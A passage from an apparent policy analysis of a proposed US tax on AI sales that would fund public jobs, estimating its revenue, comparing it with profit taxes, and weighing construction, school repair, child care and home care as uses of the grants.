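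No one knows what *e* is for AI, but at least one customer says it would accept a tax above 3%. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its use of AI tokens. On $200 billion of sales, a 10% tax would raise about $18 billion if *e* is 1. That would pay for around 180,000 jobs, or about 145,000 after paying for training, which is less than half the number needed to offset a one-point rise in unemployment.

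A more basic problem is that companies replace workers with AI mainly because it is cheaper, so a tax on that AI raises little money per worker replaced. If a company spends $20,000 a year on AI services for each worker it replaces, the 3% tax raises $600 per worker. At that rate, it would take 167 replacements to pay for one public job. Paying for a job for every worker replaced would require a 500% tax.

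Whether the Act's tax can pay for enough jobs therefore depends on how much AI use replaces no one and how many displaced workers find other jobs. Suppose only a tenth of AI sales are for replacing workers. Total sales are then $200,000 per displaced worker, and a 50% tax would pay for a job for each. If nine in ten of those workers found other jobs, a 5% tax would be enough, or a little over 6% with the training share. Both fractions are guesses, but they suggest that rates close to the Act's could pay for enough jobs if most displaced workers found new work fairly quickly. Those rates would not be enough at the Great Depression levels of unemployment that Casar warns about, unless the bill's formulas raise them very steeply.

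### Linking the tax to unemployment

If, for illustration, the sales rate rose by three points for every point of U-4 above 5%, it would be 18% at a U-4 of 10%. If AI sales stayed at $200 billion, the tax would raise $36 billion, enough to pay for 360,000 jobs before setting aside any share for training. But the five-point rise in U-4 would have left about 8.5 million more people without work, so the fund could employ about one in 24 of them.

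The extra money would also start late. In the $6 billion example, the starting rates would pay for 48,000 jobs, enough for only 4% of the roughly 1.2 million people who would have to lose their jobs before U-4 passed 5%.

**Ordinary recessions.** The Act would have raised the tax on AI after unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, although AI caused neither rise. Extra public jobs would still have been useful, since people laid off in a recession need work as much as people replaced by AI. But governments normally borrow to fund recession programs, so that they put more money into the economy than they take out. The Act would take more money from AI companies and their customers as it hired people, which would cancel part of the boost.

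U-4 can fall when people leave the labor force, even if no one finds a job. If a million of the people unemployed in November retired early, went back to college or stopped looking to care for a relative, U-4 would drop from about 4.3% to 3.7%, because none of them would count as discouraged workers. Using the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would avoid most of this problem, since that share falls when someone in the group stops working for any reason. It would still miss graduates under 25, who would need a separate measure, and it would have the same problem with recessions as U-4.

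Because the tax is annual and a grant competition would follow it, a wave of layoffs in early 2030 might not produce many new jobs until well into 2031. Unemployment insurance responds faster because people who qualify can claim it as soon as they lose their jobs. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the longer benefits in Sen. Ron Wyden's bill would start when unemployment reached 8.5%. That threshold is higher than the Act's 5%, but crossing it would affect people's incomes directly, while crossing the Act's would first change how much tax is owed. Congress could shorten the Act's delay by letting the trust fund borrow from the Treasury and repay the loan from later receipts. States already borrow from the federal government when their unemployment insurance funds run out.

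A successful program could reduce its own funding by lowering U-4, but this direct effect would be tiny at the Act's likely size. With U-4 at 6%, the assumed schedule would set a 6% tax, which would raise $12 billion and pay for 120,000 jobs. Those jobs would lower U-4 by at most 0.07 percentage points.

A general recovery is a bigger threat. If U-4 returned to 5%, the rate would go back to 3% and the fund could pay for only 60,000 of the 120,000 jobs, although the Act gives priority to permanent ones. It could pay for the other 60,000 only if AI sales had doubled. A fairly simple fix would be for the bill to fund permanent jobs with revenue from the starting rate and temporary jobs with the additional revenue.

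### Taxing AI use or taxing profits

Many of the tax specialists who oppose an AI tax would instead tax profits, capital income or consumer spending. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel ask what lawmakers want an AI tax to achieve on lost jobs, environmental damage and wider risks to society before they choose its form. Leddy quotes them as expecting a specific AI tax to do "far less than its supporters hope". They would tax income from capital more heavily because many of AI's gains will go to the owners of capital, according to the Tax Policy Center's summary in *A Spending Punt, AI Taxes, And Audit Immunity*.

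Much of their case concerns the national debt, which the Act does not try to reduce, but their doubts about revenue also apply to the number of jobs it could pay for. Based on a Congressional Budget Office estimate from December 2024, raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in roughly $14 billion a year, more than twice the $6 billion in the example.

Casar's strongest reply is that a sales tax would raise money sooner than a tax on profits. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A tax on profits would collect nothing from OpenAI for that quarter, while a 3% sales tax would collect $300 million. Companies can also use past losses to reduce the tax on later profits, so a tax on profits might not collect much until years after OpenAI became profitable.

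This is a good reason not to rely on AI companies' profits, but a weaker argument against the corporate tax as a whole, which also covers chipmakers and firms that save money by replacing staff. Some of these companies may make large profits from AI long before OpenAI does.

Casar also argues that AI sales would grow along with unemployment, so the tax would raise more when more people needed jobs. So far the two have not risen together. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year when the unemployment rate fell by half a point. That could change if AI became good enough to replace many more workers. If it never did, the tax would still raise $6 billion on $200 billion of sales. That is less than 0.1% of federal spending, so Serena Booth's prediction of "little revenue" would be right for the government, although the sum would be large for the companies paying it.

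Another objection is that AI is often an input to other products. When a hospital or a software company buys AI services, the tax raises its costs, and it may raise its own prices. Michel warns that such taxes build up at each stage of production. Suppose a software company buys $100 of access to a model, modifies it and sells its own AI service for $150. If both companies owed a 3% AI tax, the government would collect $7.50, or 5% of the final price. A value-added tax avoids this by giving businesses credit for tax their suppliers have already paid.

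*Future tax policy* (2026), by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood, separates AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. Most public finance economists would tax a consumer's chatbot subscription before a hospital's software, to avoid discouraging production. Casar's original plan would have done the opposite, with higher rates for big corporations, because business use is what replaces workers. A government should mostly avoid taxing business use if it wants to raise revenue with the least economic harm, but focus on taxing it if the aim is to slow automation.

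The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes on investment, thinks slowing automation is a mistake in itself. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu blames slow adoption of new technology for part of Europe's weaker growth since 2000 and part of Japan's stagnation since 1990. He would tax AI profits through the existing corporate income tax. Casar would welcome slower adoption and compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed new child labor laws. But a 3% tax would slow adoption too little to have anything like the effects Muresianu describes. If a firm spends 2% of its budget on AI, the tax adds 0.06% to its costs.

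Several economists also argue that workers would end up paying. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that investors can easily move capital elsewhere, so taxing it leaves workers with fewer tools and lower wages. This argument and several of Michel's are against taxes on computing power and other AI equipment, while the Act would tax the services that AI companies sell.

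The difference matters most for the risk that AI companies would move abroad. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) expects a tax on computing power to drive investment overseas, since a company can avoid a tax on American data centers by building them in another country. Moving would not avoid the Act's tax if it applied to all sales to American customers, whoever made them. If it applied only to American companies, foreign competitors would gain a 3% advantage, and a much larger one when unemployment was high.

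Michel also rejects Casar's claim that payroll taxes give companies a reason to automate. OnLabor, a labor law blog, adds that companies can deduct what they spend on AI. Michel replies that wages are deductible too, and that employers pass payroll tax on to workers as lower pay, so the tax does not make hiring more expensive. He is probably right in the long run, but in the short run employers rarely cut wages, and they cannot cut them below the legal minimum, so the tax could still affect a decision to automate a particular job.

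The critics disagree about what should replace an AI tax. Michel's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026) proposes taxing AI fortunes when their owners spend them. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, wants heavier taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations. Its *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) also lists taxes on some of the specific costs of AI as options, but does not endorse any single AI tax.

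Any of these broader taxes could pay for the same grants. They would suit a jobs program best in a severe slump, when the AI tax would need much higher rates. The critics' warnings about lost investment and shrinking sales would be much more serious at those rates. A 3% AI tax is a workable way to fund a small permanent program, but Congress would need to borrow or use general revenue for a large emergency one.

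## Spending the money on housing and infrastructure

Rep. Greg Casar's office lists building housing and modernizing infrastructure first among the uses of the grants. Both would leave something useful behind, but they are expensive ways to create jobs, because a construction grant also has to cover land, design, materials and equipment. According to *Jobs supported by each $1 million in final demand*, a comparison by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, $1 million supports 6.7 direct jobs in construction, 14.7 in home health care and 20.5 in child care.

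### Jobs per million dollars

Estimates of how many jobs construction spending creates differ mainly because they count different workers. Direct jobs are on the project itself. Supplier jobs are in the firms that make and deliver materials such as concrete, steel and windows. Re-spending jobs are created when these workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. Economists usually count in job-years, so ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both count as ten job-years.

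*Employment Impacts of New U.S. Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Infrastructure Laws* (Pollin, Wicks-Lim and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of the US economy to estimate all three types. For each $1 million spent on roads, bridges and ports, it estimates 3.9 direct jobs, 3.0 supplier jobs and 3.7 re-spending jobs. Only 2.6 of the direct jobs are in the construction industry, and the rest are in transport, manufacturing and services.

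*National Impact of Home Building and Remodeling* (Emrath 2020) estimated that building an average new rental apartment creates 1.25 jobs in building firms and their suppliers. At a construction value of $169,000 per apartment, that is 7.4 jobs per $1 million. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, although many building subcontractors are one-person businesses.

| Jobs per $1 million | Direct | Direct and suppliers | All three types |
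|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, bridges and ports (Pollin and colleagues) | 3.9 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Buildings (Pollin and colleagues) | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| Land and resilience projects (Pollin and colleagues) | 6.6 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| New rental apartments (Emrath) | – | 7.4 | – |
| Home remodeling (Emrath) | – | 7.5 | – |

The low direct figures are plausible because a different method gives similar ones. *The direct employment impact of public investment* (2024), which uses company records from 41 countries, estimates that infrastructure spending in advanced economies creates 3 to 7 direct jobs per $1 million. For schools and hospitals, the average is about 3, according to the IMF's *Putting Public Investment to Work* (2021).

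Politicians tend to quote the broadest count, which includes direct, supplier and re-spending jobs. The White House estimated in 2011 that $1 billion of highway and transit money would support 13,000 jobs for a year, more than three times the number of direct jobs in the table. The Federal Highway Administration's *Employment Impacts of Highway Infrastructure Investment* breaks the 13,000 down by type of job. The agency has stopped using its own estimate of 27,800 jobs per $1 billion for 2007, and warns that rising wages and material prices gradually reduce the number of jobs that $1 billion supports.

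At four direct jobs per $1 million, a year of work costs $250,000. That is about twice the earlier estimate of $127,000 per construction laborer, which fits a crew doing simple work with few materials. If the $4.8 billion left for grants in the $6 billion example were spent on entire building projects, it would pay for about 19,000 direct jobs instead of 38,000, and fewer at current prices.

### The need for homes, repairs and builders

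Estimates of the US housing shortage run from a few million homes to more than seven million. Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage company, estimated 3.7 million in late 2024, based on how many more households would form if homes were cheaper and how many homes stand empty in a healthy market. In 2025 the property website Zillow compared the number of vacant homes for sale or rent with the number of households sharing a home with nonrelatives, and got 4.7 million. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's 2025 figure of 7.1 million covers only rental homes that the poorest tenants could afford. That shortage is partly due to low incomes, since a new apartment does not help a family that cannot pay even the apartment's running costs.

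The grants would make little difference to any of these numbers. At an assumed $330,000 per apartment, including land and design, $4.8 billion would build about 14,500 apartments a year, or 0.4% of Freddie Mac's estimate.

The infrastructure gap is larger still. The American Society of Civil Engineers expects funding to fall $3.7 trillion short of what the country needs over ten years. Its members would do some of the extra work, but the roads are clearly in poor shape. In 2023, 39% of pavement was poor or mediocre, according to the society's *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* (2025). Using a stricter definition and counting only roads eligible for federal money, Streetsblog USA's *Congress Gave States Enough Money to Fix Every Road in America* (2026) puts the share in poor condition at about 16% in 2024. Part of the problem is how states spend what they have. McCahill (2025), in *Repairing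 highways is better for the economy than expanding them*, points out that the country spends about $27 billion a year on new and wider highways despite a $1 trillion repair backlog in roads and bridges.

The program would have enough useful projects but might struggle to find people to build them. Construction unemployment was 3.6% in October 2026, compared with 4.1% across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Phillips's *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October* (2026) reported 259,000 construction openings at the end of that month, 32% more than a year earlier. The number of jobseekers with construction experience fell sharply in September, according to Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Another 19,000 vacancies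 would do little for unemployed people who lack the skills to fill the existing ones.

AI companies, which the Act would tax, are competing for the same electricians that the grants would need. Data center construction was up 46% in a year, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026).

### From a grant to a building site

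Many American cities allow only detached houses on most of their residential land. To build apartments there, a county would first have to change the zoning, usually after public hearings where neighbors can object. It would then need building permits, and often an environmental review if it used federal money. The new agency could avoid much of this delay by favoring sites where apartments are already legal.

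The county would also need land, and buying it employs almost no one. According to McCahill, land accounts for around 10% of the cost of highway construction and considerably more in cities. Building on a site the county already owns, such as an unused parking lot, would save money and time.

Large federally funded highway projects can take 9 to 19 years from planning to completion, according to an older federal estimate that Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) cites. An apartment building is much quicker, but even a fast one could take a year of preparation and 18 months of construction. The AI tax rate could fall back before either is finished. The new agency would have to set aside a building's full cost at the start to avoid leaving it half finished.

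The county would then need workers in the right trades. Electricians and plumbers usually train for four or five years as apprentices, and most states require a license. Because apprentices learn beside qualified workers, a shortage of electricians limits how many new ones the trade can train. If no electrician is available to do the wiring, the drywall crew has to wait too.

*Additional Infrastructure Spending Would Employ Few New Workers*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that infrastructure spending does little to reduce unemployment because the work requires skills and equipment. It adds that prevailing-wage rules, which may or may not apply to the Act's grants, raise costs by almost 10%. The point about skills and equipment holds for building a new highway, but much less for repainting a school.

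### Higher prices instead of more building

Suppose a metropolitan area has 1,000 electricians, all busy, and a grant-funded project needs 50. The project can get them only by paying more than private builders do. Some electricians might work overtime or move from elsewhere, but most of the 50 would leave private projects. Total construction would hardly change, and construction costs would rise. If private building had slumped and 200 electricians were out of work, the project could hire 50 of them at the usual wage without delaying other projects.

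Rising costs can reduce how much infrastructure a spending bill buys. Highway construction costs rose 63% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, so the 2021 infrastructure law's highway money for 2022 to 2025 bought 32% less than it would have at 2021 prices, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Increases in Highway Construction Costs Reduced the Economic Value* (2026). Pew Charitable Trusts attributes the increase to material prices, labor shortages and surging demand. The law's own spending can explain only part of the increase, because costs rose fastest in fiscal 2022, when supply chains were disrupted and asphalt was expensive, and by just 0.6% in fiscal 2025, when the law was still funding roads.

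In the $6 billion example, the grants would be too small to raise national prices, since Americans spend more than $2 trillion a year on construction. They could still raise prices in a small county that won a large award. At four jobs per $1 million, an emergency program that directly employed 1.7 million people, or one percentage point of unemployment, would cost $425 billion, about a fifth of annual US construction spending. Without a deep slump in private building, much of that money would go into higher prices.

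Mass unemployment from AI would not necessarily bring such a slump. If office jobs disappeared, developers would probably build fewer offices and homes, but data centers would still need electricians. U-4 would not show whether construction workers were out of work, so the new agency should check each state's construction unemployment rate before funding new buildings there. In September 2026 that rate ranged from 1.7% in Maryland to 9.5% in North Dakota, according to Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Rate Falls 0.3% Year Over Year* (2026).

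### Repair and maintenance

Repairing a school roof requires no rezoning or new land. Repairs also require less spending on plans and permits, so the money reaches workers sooner, according to Smart Growth America's *New report reveals smart transportation spending creates jobs, grows the economy*. The group, which campaigns for repair and public transit, estimates that road repair creates 16% more jobs per dollar than building new roads. ACEEE's *Maximizing State Transportation Investments* (2026) also finds that highway maintenance creates more direct jobs than expansion.

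McCahill cites a smaller gap of 12%, with 10,421 job-years per $1 billion for resurfacing and 9,316 for new highways. But these figures leave out the cost of land. If land takes 10% of a new highway's budget, the gap grows to 24%. Public transit creates more work per dollar than either kind of road project. Under the 2009 Recovery Act, transit spending produced 70% more hours of work per dollar than highway spending, and preventive maintenance produced the most of the main transit categories, according to Transportation for America's *Road and public transit maintenance creates more jobs than building new highways* (2021).

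Repair's advantage over new construction almost disappears in housing, where Emrath's estimates for remodeling and new apartments are nearly identical. Those estimates leave out self-employed workers, however, which could hide a difference. The better argument for repairing buildings is that beginners can do more of the work. They can learn to paint, patch walls, fit insulation or clear drains in weeks, although rewiring a classroom or replacing a boiler still takes a licensed worker.

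The Recovery Act let states spend road money on either repair or new construction. Eleven states spent less than half of theirs on repair, and nine of those had worse roads in 2017 than in 2009, according to Smart Growth America's *If we want an infrastructure stimulus, there are valuable lessons to learn*. To make the bill's grants favor repair, Congress would have to reserve money for it.

### How quickly earlier laws created work

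The Recovery Act, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis, shows that public works can start fast. It gave states $26 billion for surface transportation projects, by Transportation for America's count. Within twelve months, states had begun $20.6 billion of highway projects, which saved or created nearly 280,000 direct construction jobs, according to Building Design+Construction's *More construction firms likely to perform stimulus-funded work*. That is about 13,600 jobs per $1 billion, well above the 9,700 estimated earlier. The job count is probably too high, because no one can observe a "saved" job, and some of the jobs may have lasted only a few months. Total construction employment was still falling, by 75,000 in one month.

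States could move quickly because their highway departments already had lists of planned projects, and because workers were plentiful. Construction unemployment reached 27% in February 2010. The Act's first grants would probably be slower, and the grantees would have to compete for workers in today's labor market.

The 2021 law put money into a much tighter market. It spread $379.3 billion for highways over five fiscal years. By the law's third year, highway, street and bridge contractors employed 41,000 more people than in 2021, according to the road builders' association ARTBA. The model by Pollin and colleagues implies that the law's spending on roads, bridges and ports would support about 194,000 direct construction jobs a year, almost five times that increase.

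Both numbers could be right. The model includes everyone working on projects the law paid for, many of whom would have built roads under the previous highway program. ARTBA's number is the net growth of the workforce, which is closer to what matters for unemployment.

### When the project ends

Workers constructing an apartment building are out of work once it is finished, unless another project follows. This is normal in a strong market, and a laborer with 18 months of experience would have a good chance of finding another job, but in a slump the laborer could be unemployed again. The new agency's priority for permanent full-time jobs is therefore a poor fit for construction.

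It suits workers who operate and maintain infrastructure much better. More than 77% of infrastructure workers operate assets such as buses and ports over many years, according to Brookings' *Summer construction makes up only a fraction of all infrastructure jobs*. Operating highways also takes more labor and less heavy equipment than building them, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Operations Spending as a Catalyst for Job Growth*, though many of the operations jobs involve electronics. A grant could pay for a standing maintenance crew at a school district or transit agency. But local governments normally pay for such crews themselves, so the grant would be more likely to replace local spending than a grant for a new building would.

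Robots could also end some of these jobs. Contractors already use machines that tie reinforcing steel, finish drywall, mark floor plans on concrete and drive piles. Even so, the industry employed 1.3% more people in September 2026 than a year earlier, and hourly pay rose 4.3%, according to the Associated General Contractors of America. These figures are weak evidence about the early 2030s, when the first grant-funded buildings might go up.

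New construction on open ground is probably easier to automate than repairs in old buildings, where workers have to deal with whatever they find behind the walls. AI may affect design and permitting before it takes over much site work. If it could draft plans and check them against building codes, projects would start sooner and employ fewer architects and engineers.

### Ten million dollars for apartments or school repairs

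Suppose a county wins $10 million in January 2030 and can either build apartments on a site with suitable zoning or repair its schools. The estimates below start from the figure of four direct jobs per $1 million spent on buildings, reduced to 3.2 on the assumption that costs have risen 25% since 2021. The figure for repairs is 16% higher, matching the difference between repairs and new construction in road work.

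| | Apartment building | School repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Land, design and permits | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Direct work | 26 job-years | 35 job-years |
| Start on site | January 2031 | June 2030 |
| Duration | 18 months | 24 months |
| Average number of workers | 17 | 18 |
| Result | 30 apartments | Repaired schools |

If the county had to rezone the site, construction of the apartments could easily start a year later. At the schools, noisy or dusty work has to wait until the pupils are away. Doing all the school work in two ten-week summers would take about 90 workers, who would need other jobs for the rest of the year. To keep 18 people busy for two years instead, the district would have to save outdoor work and work in empty buildings for term time.

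The type of repair makes an even bigger difference. With new boilers and ventilation systems, much of the budget goes to equipment. If the district chose mostly painting, patching and simple carpentry, at $127,000 per worker, the same money would pay for about 75 job-years, enough to employ 15 people for five years. That would come much closer to the permanent jobs the Act favors. Older proposals for school repair were similarly labor-intensive. EPI expected $30 billion to employ nearly 240,000 people, or eight per $1 million, at a time when 1.5 million construction workers were unemployed. In another proposal, EPI expected $20 billion to create 250,000 jobs, with $6 billion going to materials and supplies.

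The repairs could still add fewer jobs than the apartments. If the district would have paid for half of the repairs anyway, the grant would add only about 18 of the 35 job-years. The apartments would add all 26 if local builders were short of work, but far fewer if the project drew its crew from private sites. A county with idle builders and a site ready to build on has good reason to choose the apartments, which would also house 30 families for decades. Where builders are busy, simple school repairs are the better use of the money, provided the district has to keep up its own maintenance budget.

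## Spending the money on child care and elder care

Spending $10 million on home care would pay for about 139 job-years, compared with 26 on an apartment building or 35 on school repairs. Home care provides more job-years because more than four-fifths of the $72,000 yearly cost per aide goes to pay and benefits for aides and their supervisors.

Home care programs could begin hiring within weeks of an award, because they need no building site and most aides learn the work on the job or in a short course. Child care can take longer. Many states require centers to have a license, and staff often have to pass a background check and complete some training, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Childcare Workers*. A school or nonprofit with empty rooms in a licensed center could avoid most of the wait.

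The drawback is that the cost recurs every year, because aides stop visiting when they are no longer paid. A county with 50 aides would need $3.6 million for them this year and at least as much next year.

### The care workforce

Home health and personal care aides already outnumber workers in almost every other occupation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* projects 18% more of them by 2035, mainly because the population is aging. The bureau expects the number of child care workers to fall slightly because birth rates are slowing and rising prices deter parents from using child care. A care company's press release in Washington City Paper gives the bureau's latest projection of openings for aides, and O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* lists the newest pay figure for child care workers.

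| | Home health and personal care aides | Child care workers |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay, 2025 | $35,800 | $34,980 |
| Jobs | 4,677,100 (2025) | 991,600 (2024) |
| Projected change over ten years | +847,300 | −29,200 |
| Openings per year | 760,500 | 160,200 |
| Share leaving the occupation each year | about 13% | about 17% |

The last row follows from the others because the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines openings as new jobs plus departures from the occupation. Almost nine in ten openings for aides, and all of those for child care workers, come from people leaving the occupation. Individual employers lose staff faster than this, since these departures don't include aides who move to another agency.

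Both occupations pay about 30% less than the median for all jobs, which was $50,980 in 2025. Child care pay rose 9% in a year, three times as fast as the overall median, but one year's change in this survey can be misleading.

### Why care jobs pay so little

A child care worker can look after only a few children at once, and most states set a limit. With a limit of four babies per worker, raising a worker's pay to the national median would cost about $17,000 a year with payroll tax, or $4,300 per baby. That is about a third of the average fee, and many families could not pay that much more. A couple who both earn the minimum wage would already have to spend roughly 40% of their income on child care, according to the White House (2023).

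Public money covers much less of the cost for young children than for older ones. *The Static Nature of the Childcare Workforce, 1990 to 2025* (Sadowski, 2026) cites estimates for 2019 of $12,800 in public spending per elementary-age child, $2,800 per three- or four-year-old and about $500 per child under three. Workers are also paid more where public funding is greater. In May 2024, child care workers earned a median of $17.33 an hour in public schools and $14.56 in day care businesses.

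In elder care, Medicaid's rates usually limit what agencies can pay their workers. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for most long-term home care, and each state sets the rate it pays agencies. If the rate were $27 an hour, an agency paying the median wage of about $17 would have around $8.50 left after payroll tax for travel, supervision, insurance and its office. A $3 raise would use up more than a third of that. The agency cannot charge Medicaid more, and the 2025 budget law's cuts to federal Medicaid spending make it harder for states to raise their rates.

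### Too few jobs or too little pay?

If aides are scarce because agencies cannot fill existing jobs, funding more jobs on the same terms will mostly create more vacancies. The bureau assumes full employment in its target year and does not project labor shortages, so its projection of 760,500 openings a year measures turnover and growth rather than unmet need, and does not show whether agencies are struggling to fill jobs.

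There is evidence for both explanations. Several hundred thousand people are on state waiting lists for Medicaid home care, which suggests that states are paying for too few hours. But low pay is also a problem, at least in child care. Wages there grew more slowly than in other low-paid jobs during the pandemic recovery, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Early Educators' Wage Growth Lagged Behind Other Low-Paid Occupations*. A child care center that pays less than a nearby warehouse will have trouble keeping staff even if it has the money to fund more positions.

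With unemployment at 4%, low pay probably limits hiring more than the number of funded posts does in most places. In a deep slump, more people would accept current wages, so the number of funded posts would matter more.

The Act's wage floor is too low to make care jobs easier to fill, and the competition for grants could make hiring harder. An applicant offering $21 an hour would promise fewer jobs per dollar than one offering $17, so reviewers who ranked applications by jobs per dollar would favor the lower-paid jobs, which are the hardest to fill.

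### One hundred aides at current pay and under the Act

The table compares the yearly cost of 100 full-time aides on typical terms with the cost under the Act. The last column adds a raise of $3 an hour, which the Act would allow but not require.

| Yearly cost of 100 aides | Current terms | The Act's standards | The Act's standards plus $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $3,580,000 | $3,580,000 | $4,204,000 |
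| Payroll tax | $274,000 | $274,000 | $322,000 |
| Health coverage | $300,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Paid family and medical leave | – | $89,000 | $104,000 |
| **Total** | **$4.15 million** | **$5.34 million** | **$6.03 million** |

The estimate for current terms assumes that employers spend an average of $3,000 per aide on health coverage, since many aides get none through work. The Act's column uses the earlier figure of $14,000 for coverage comparable to that of federal employees, and assumes that ten aides a year take the full 12 weeks of leave. All three cases exclude the costs of supervision, travel and administration.

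The Act's standards would cost about $1.19 million more a year, or 29%, and health coverage accounts for over 90% of the difference. For the same money, the employer could hire 28 more aides on current terms or raise all 100 aides' pay by about $5.30 an hour. Aides with no insurance might well prefer the coverage, but those already covered through a spouse or Medicaid would probably prefer the raise. Letting employers put part of the $14,000 into wages for workers with other coverage would make the jobs easier to fill at no extra cost.

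Lower turnover would recover a little of the money. If better terms prevented 20 departures a year, each costing $4,000 in recruitment and training, the employer would save $80,000 a year.

### The 2021 child care grants

In March 2021, Congress gave child care providers $24 billion to help them survive the pandemic. White House economists estimated the effects in *Did Stabilization Funds Help Mothers Get Back to Work* (2023). They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. For child care workers, the comparison group was schoolteachers.

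By early 2023, the grants had raised child care employment by roughly 7% and pay by about 10%, or $3,800 a year, relative to teachers, according to the summary by CLASP (2024), an anti-poverty group. The White House also estimated that families saved about $1,250 per child a year, nearly 10% of the average price.

These estimates are probably too high. Child care lost a much larger share of its jobs than schools did in 2020, so its employment had further to rebound with or without grants. Wages also rose quickly in most low-paid work in 2021 and 2022, while teachers' salaries adjust slowly.

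Even at face value, the grants were an expensive way to add jobs. If they added 70,000 jobs, which is 7 percent of about a million workers, and each lasted two years, the program paid about $171,000 per job-year, more than twice the cost of a home care aide under the Act. The figure is rough because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns, counts of child care workers vary widely with the definition.

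The cost was high because most of the money was spent on things other than adding jobs. Raises of $3,800 for a million workers over two years would account for nearly a third of the money. In a survey by RAPID (2023), 64% of providers said they had spent grant money on supplies and about 42% on utilities, rent or mortgages, while hiring staff and enrolling more children were the least common uses. But 24% said they would have had to close without the grants. The Act's grants would be tied to hiring, so they should add more jobs per dollar, but they would do less for a center about to close.

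The grants ended in September 2023. Progress on prices and mothers' employment then slowed, according to the White House's *Impacts of the Expiration of Federal Child Care Stabilization Funding* (2024), though states that added their own money may have done better. Sadowski, using national survey data, finds that staff turnover has returned to nearly its pre-pandemic level, so a few years of extra money did not change the job enough for workers to stay after the funding ended.

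### Higher pay, turnover and quality

A trial in Virginia gives clearer evidence on pay. *The Effects of Financial Incentives on Teacher Turnover in Early Childhood Settings* (Bassok, Doromal and colleagues, 2021) studied a state bonus of up to $1,500 over eight months, offered to early educators at sites chosen by lottery. At child care centers, 30% of teachers who weren't offered the bonus left during that time, compared with 15% of those who were. That works out at $10,000 for each departure prevented. Teachers had to stay at their site to collect the money, so an ordinary raise of the same size, about $1 an hour, might have a smaller effect.

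Better pay also seems to improve care. *Worker Earnings, Service Quality, and Firm Profitability* (Ruffini 2022) examines nursing homes in places where the minimum wage rose. Staff stayed longer, inspectors found fewer violations, and fewer residents died.

Some people would take these jobs only because they could find no other work, and they might be impatient or careless. Recessions also bring many such workers into care, with better results than this worry suggests. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (Stevens, Miller et al., 2015) found that US nursing homes were better staffed when unemployment was high, and that much of the fall in deaths during recessions was among elderly people. Having enough staff may matter more than having only enthusiastic ones. Home care is riskier than a nursing home, though, because no colleague is there to notice neglect. A paid trial period with supervised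 visits would let the aide and the employer find out whether the aide is suited to the work.

### Parents and relatives who could take jobs

Cheaper care also lets parents and other relatives take paid work. The White House's *Historic Biden-Harris Administration Investments in Child Care Recovery Lowered Costs* (2023) estimates that the 2021 grants raised employment among mothers of young children by three percentage points, and that the program's benefits were about twice its costs.

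The three-point estimate is hard to reconcile with the number of jobs added in child care. About 14 million American women have a child under six, so three points would be 420,000 mothers. The 70,000 extra workers would have cared for only 350,000 children at five children each. Lower prices and more reliable hours at existing centers could explain part of the gap. But remote work also spread during those years, and it probably helped mothers of small children more than the women they were compared with. The true effect of the grants was probably well below three points.

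A more cautious estimate for the Act starts with 100 child care workers and 500 places. If half the places went to children who would otherwise have had no paid care, and one in five of those places let a parent take a job, 50 parents would start work. Both fractions are assumptions, but if they are right, the cost per additional job would fall by a third.

The effect of 100 home care aides would be smaller, because an aide looks after one person at a time. After travel, leave and training, each might provide 30 hours of care a week. If each client received 20 hours a week, roughly what a relative would need to hold a part-time job, the 100 aides could serve 150 people. On the same assumptions, 15 relatives would start work. Many family caregivers are past retirement age, which would lower the number further.

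All of this depends on whether care is available during working hours and whether there are jobs to take. In a slump caused by AI, many of these parents and relatives would compete with laid-off office workers for the same vacancies.

### Drawing staff from existing providers

Private agencies would struggle to keep experienced aides. A grant-funded job could offer benefits worth over $10,000 a year more for the same work, and the agencies could not match that at Medicaid's rates. Sadowski notes a similar risk from public pre-kindergarten, which has drawn educated staff into schools and may have left centers and home-based providers short of qualified workers for babies and toddlers.

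Competition for staff can push employers to improve pay and conditions, but only if they can pass on the cost. Many care providers also could not apply for a grant themselves. Among child care workers, 21% are self-employed and 18% work for private households, and for-profit centers seem to be excluded too. The new agency could limit the damage by requiring grantees to recruit mainly from outside the care workforce.

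Raising Medicaid rates, on condition that agencies pass the increase on to their workers, would avoid this problem because it would raise pay in existing jobs as well as new ones. Congress could do this without a new agency because the federal government already pays at least half of Medicaid's cost. But spread across all 4.7 million aides, the $4.8 billion left for grants in the $6 billion example would raise pay by less than 50 cents an hour if everyone worked full-time. Education & Workforce Committee Democrats' *Scott, Grijalva, Lee Introduce Bill to Invest in Direct Care Workers* (2026) announced a separate House bill aimed at the same workforce.

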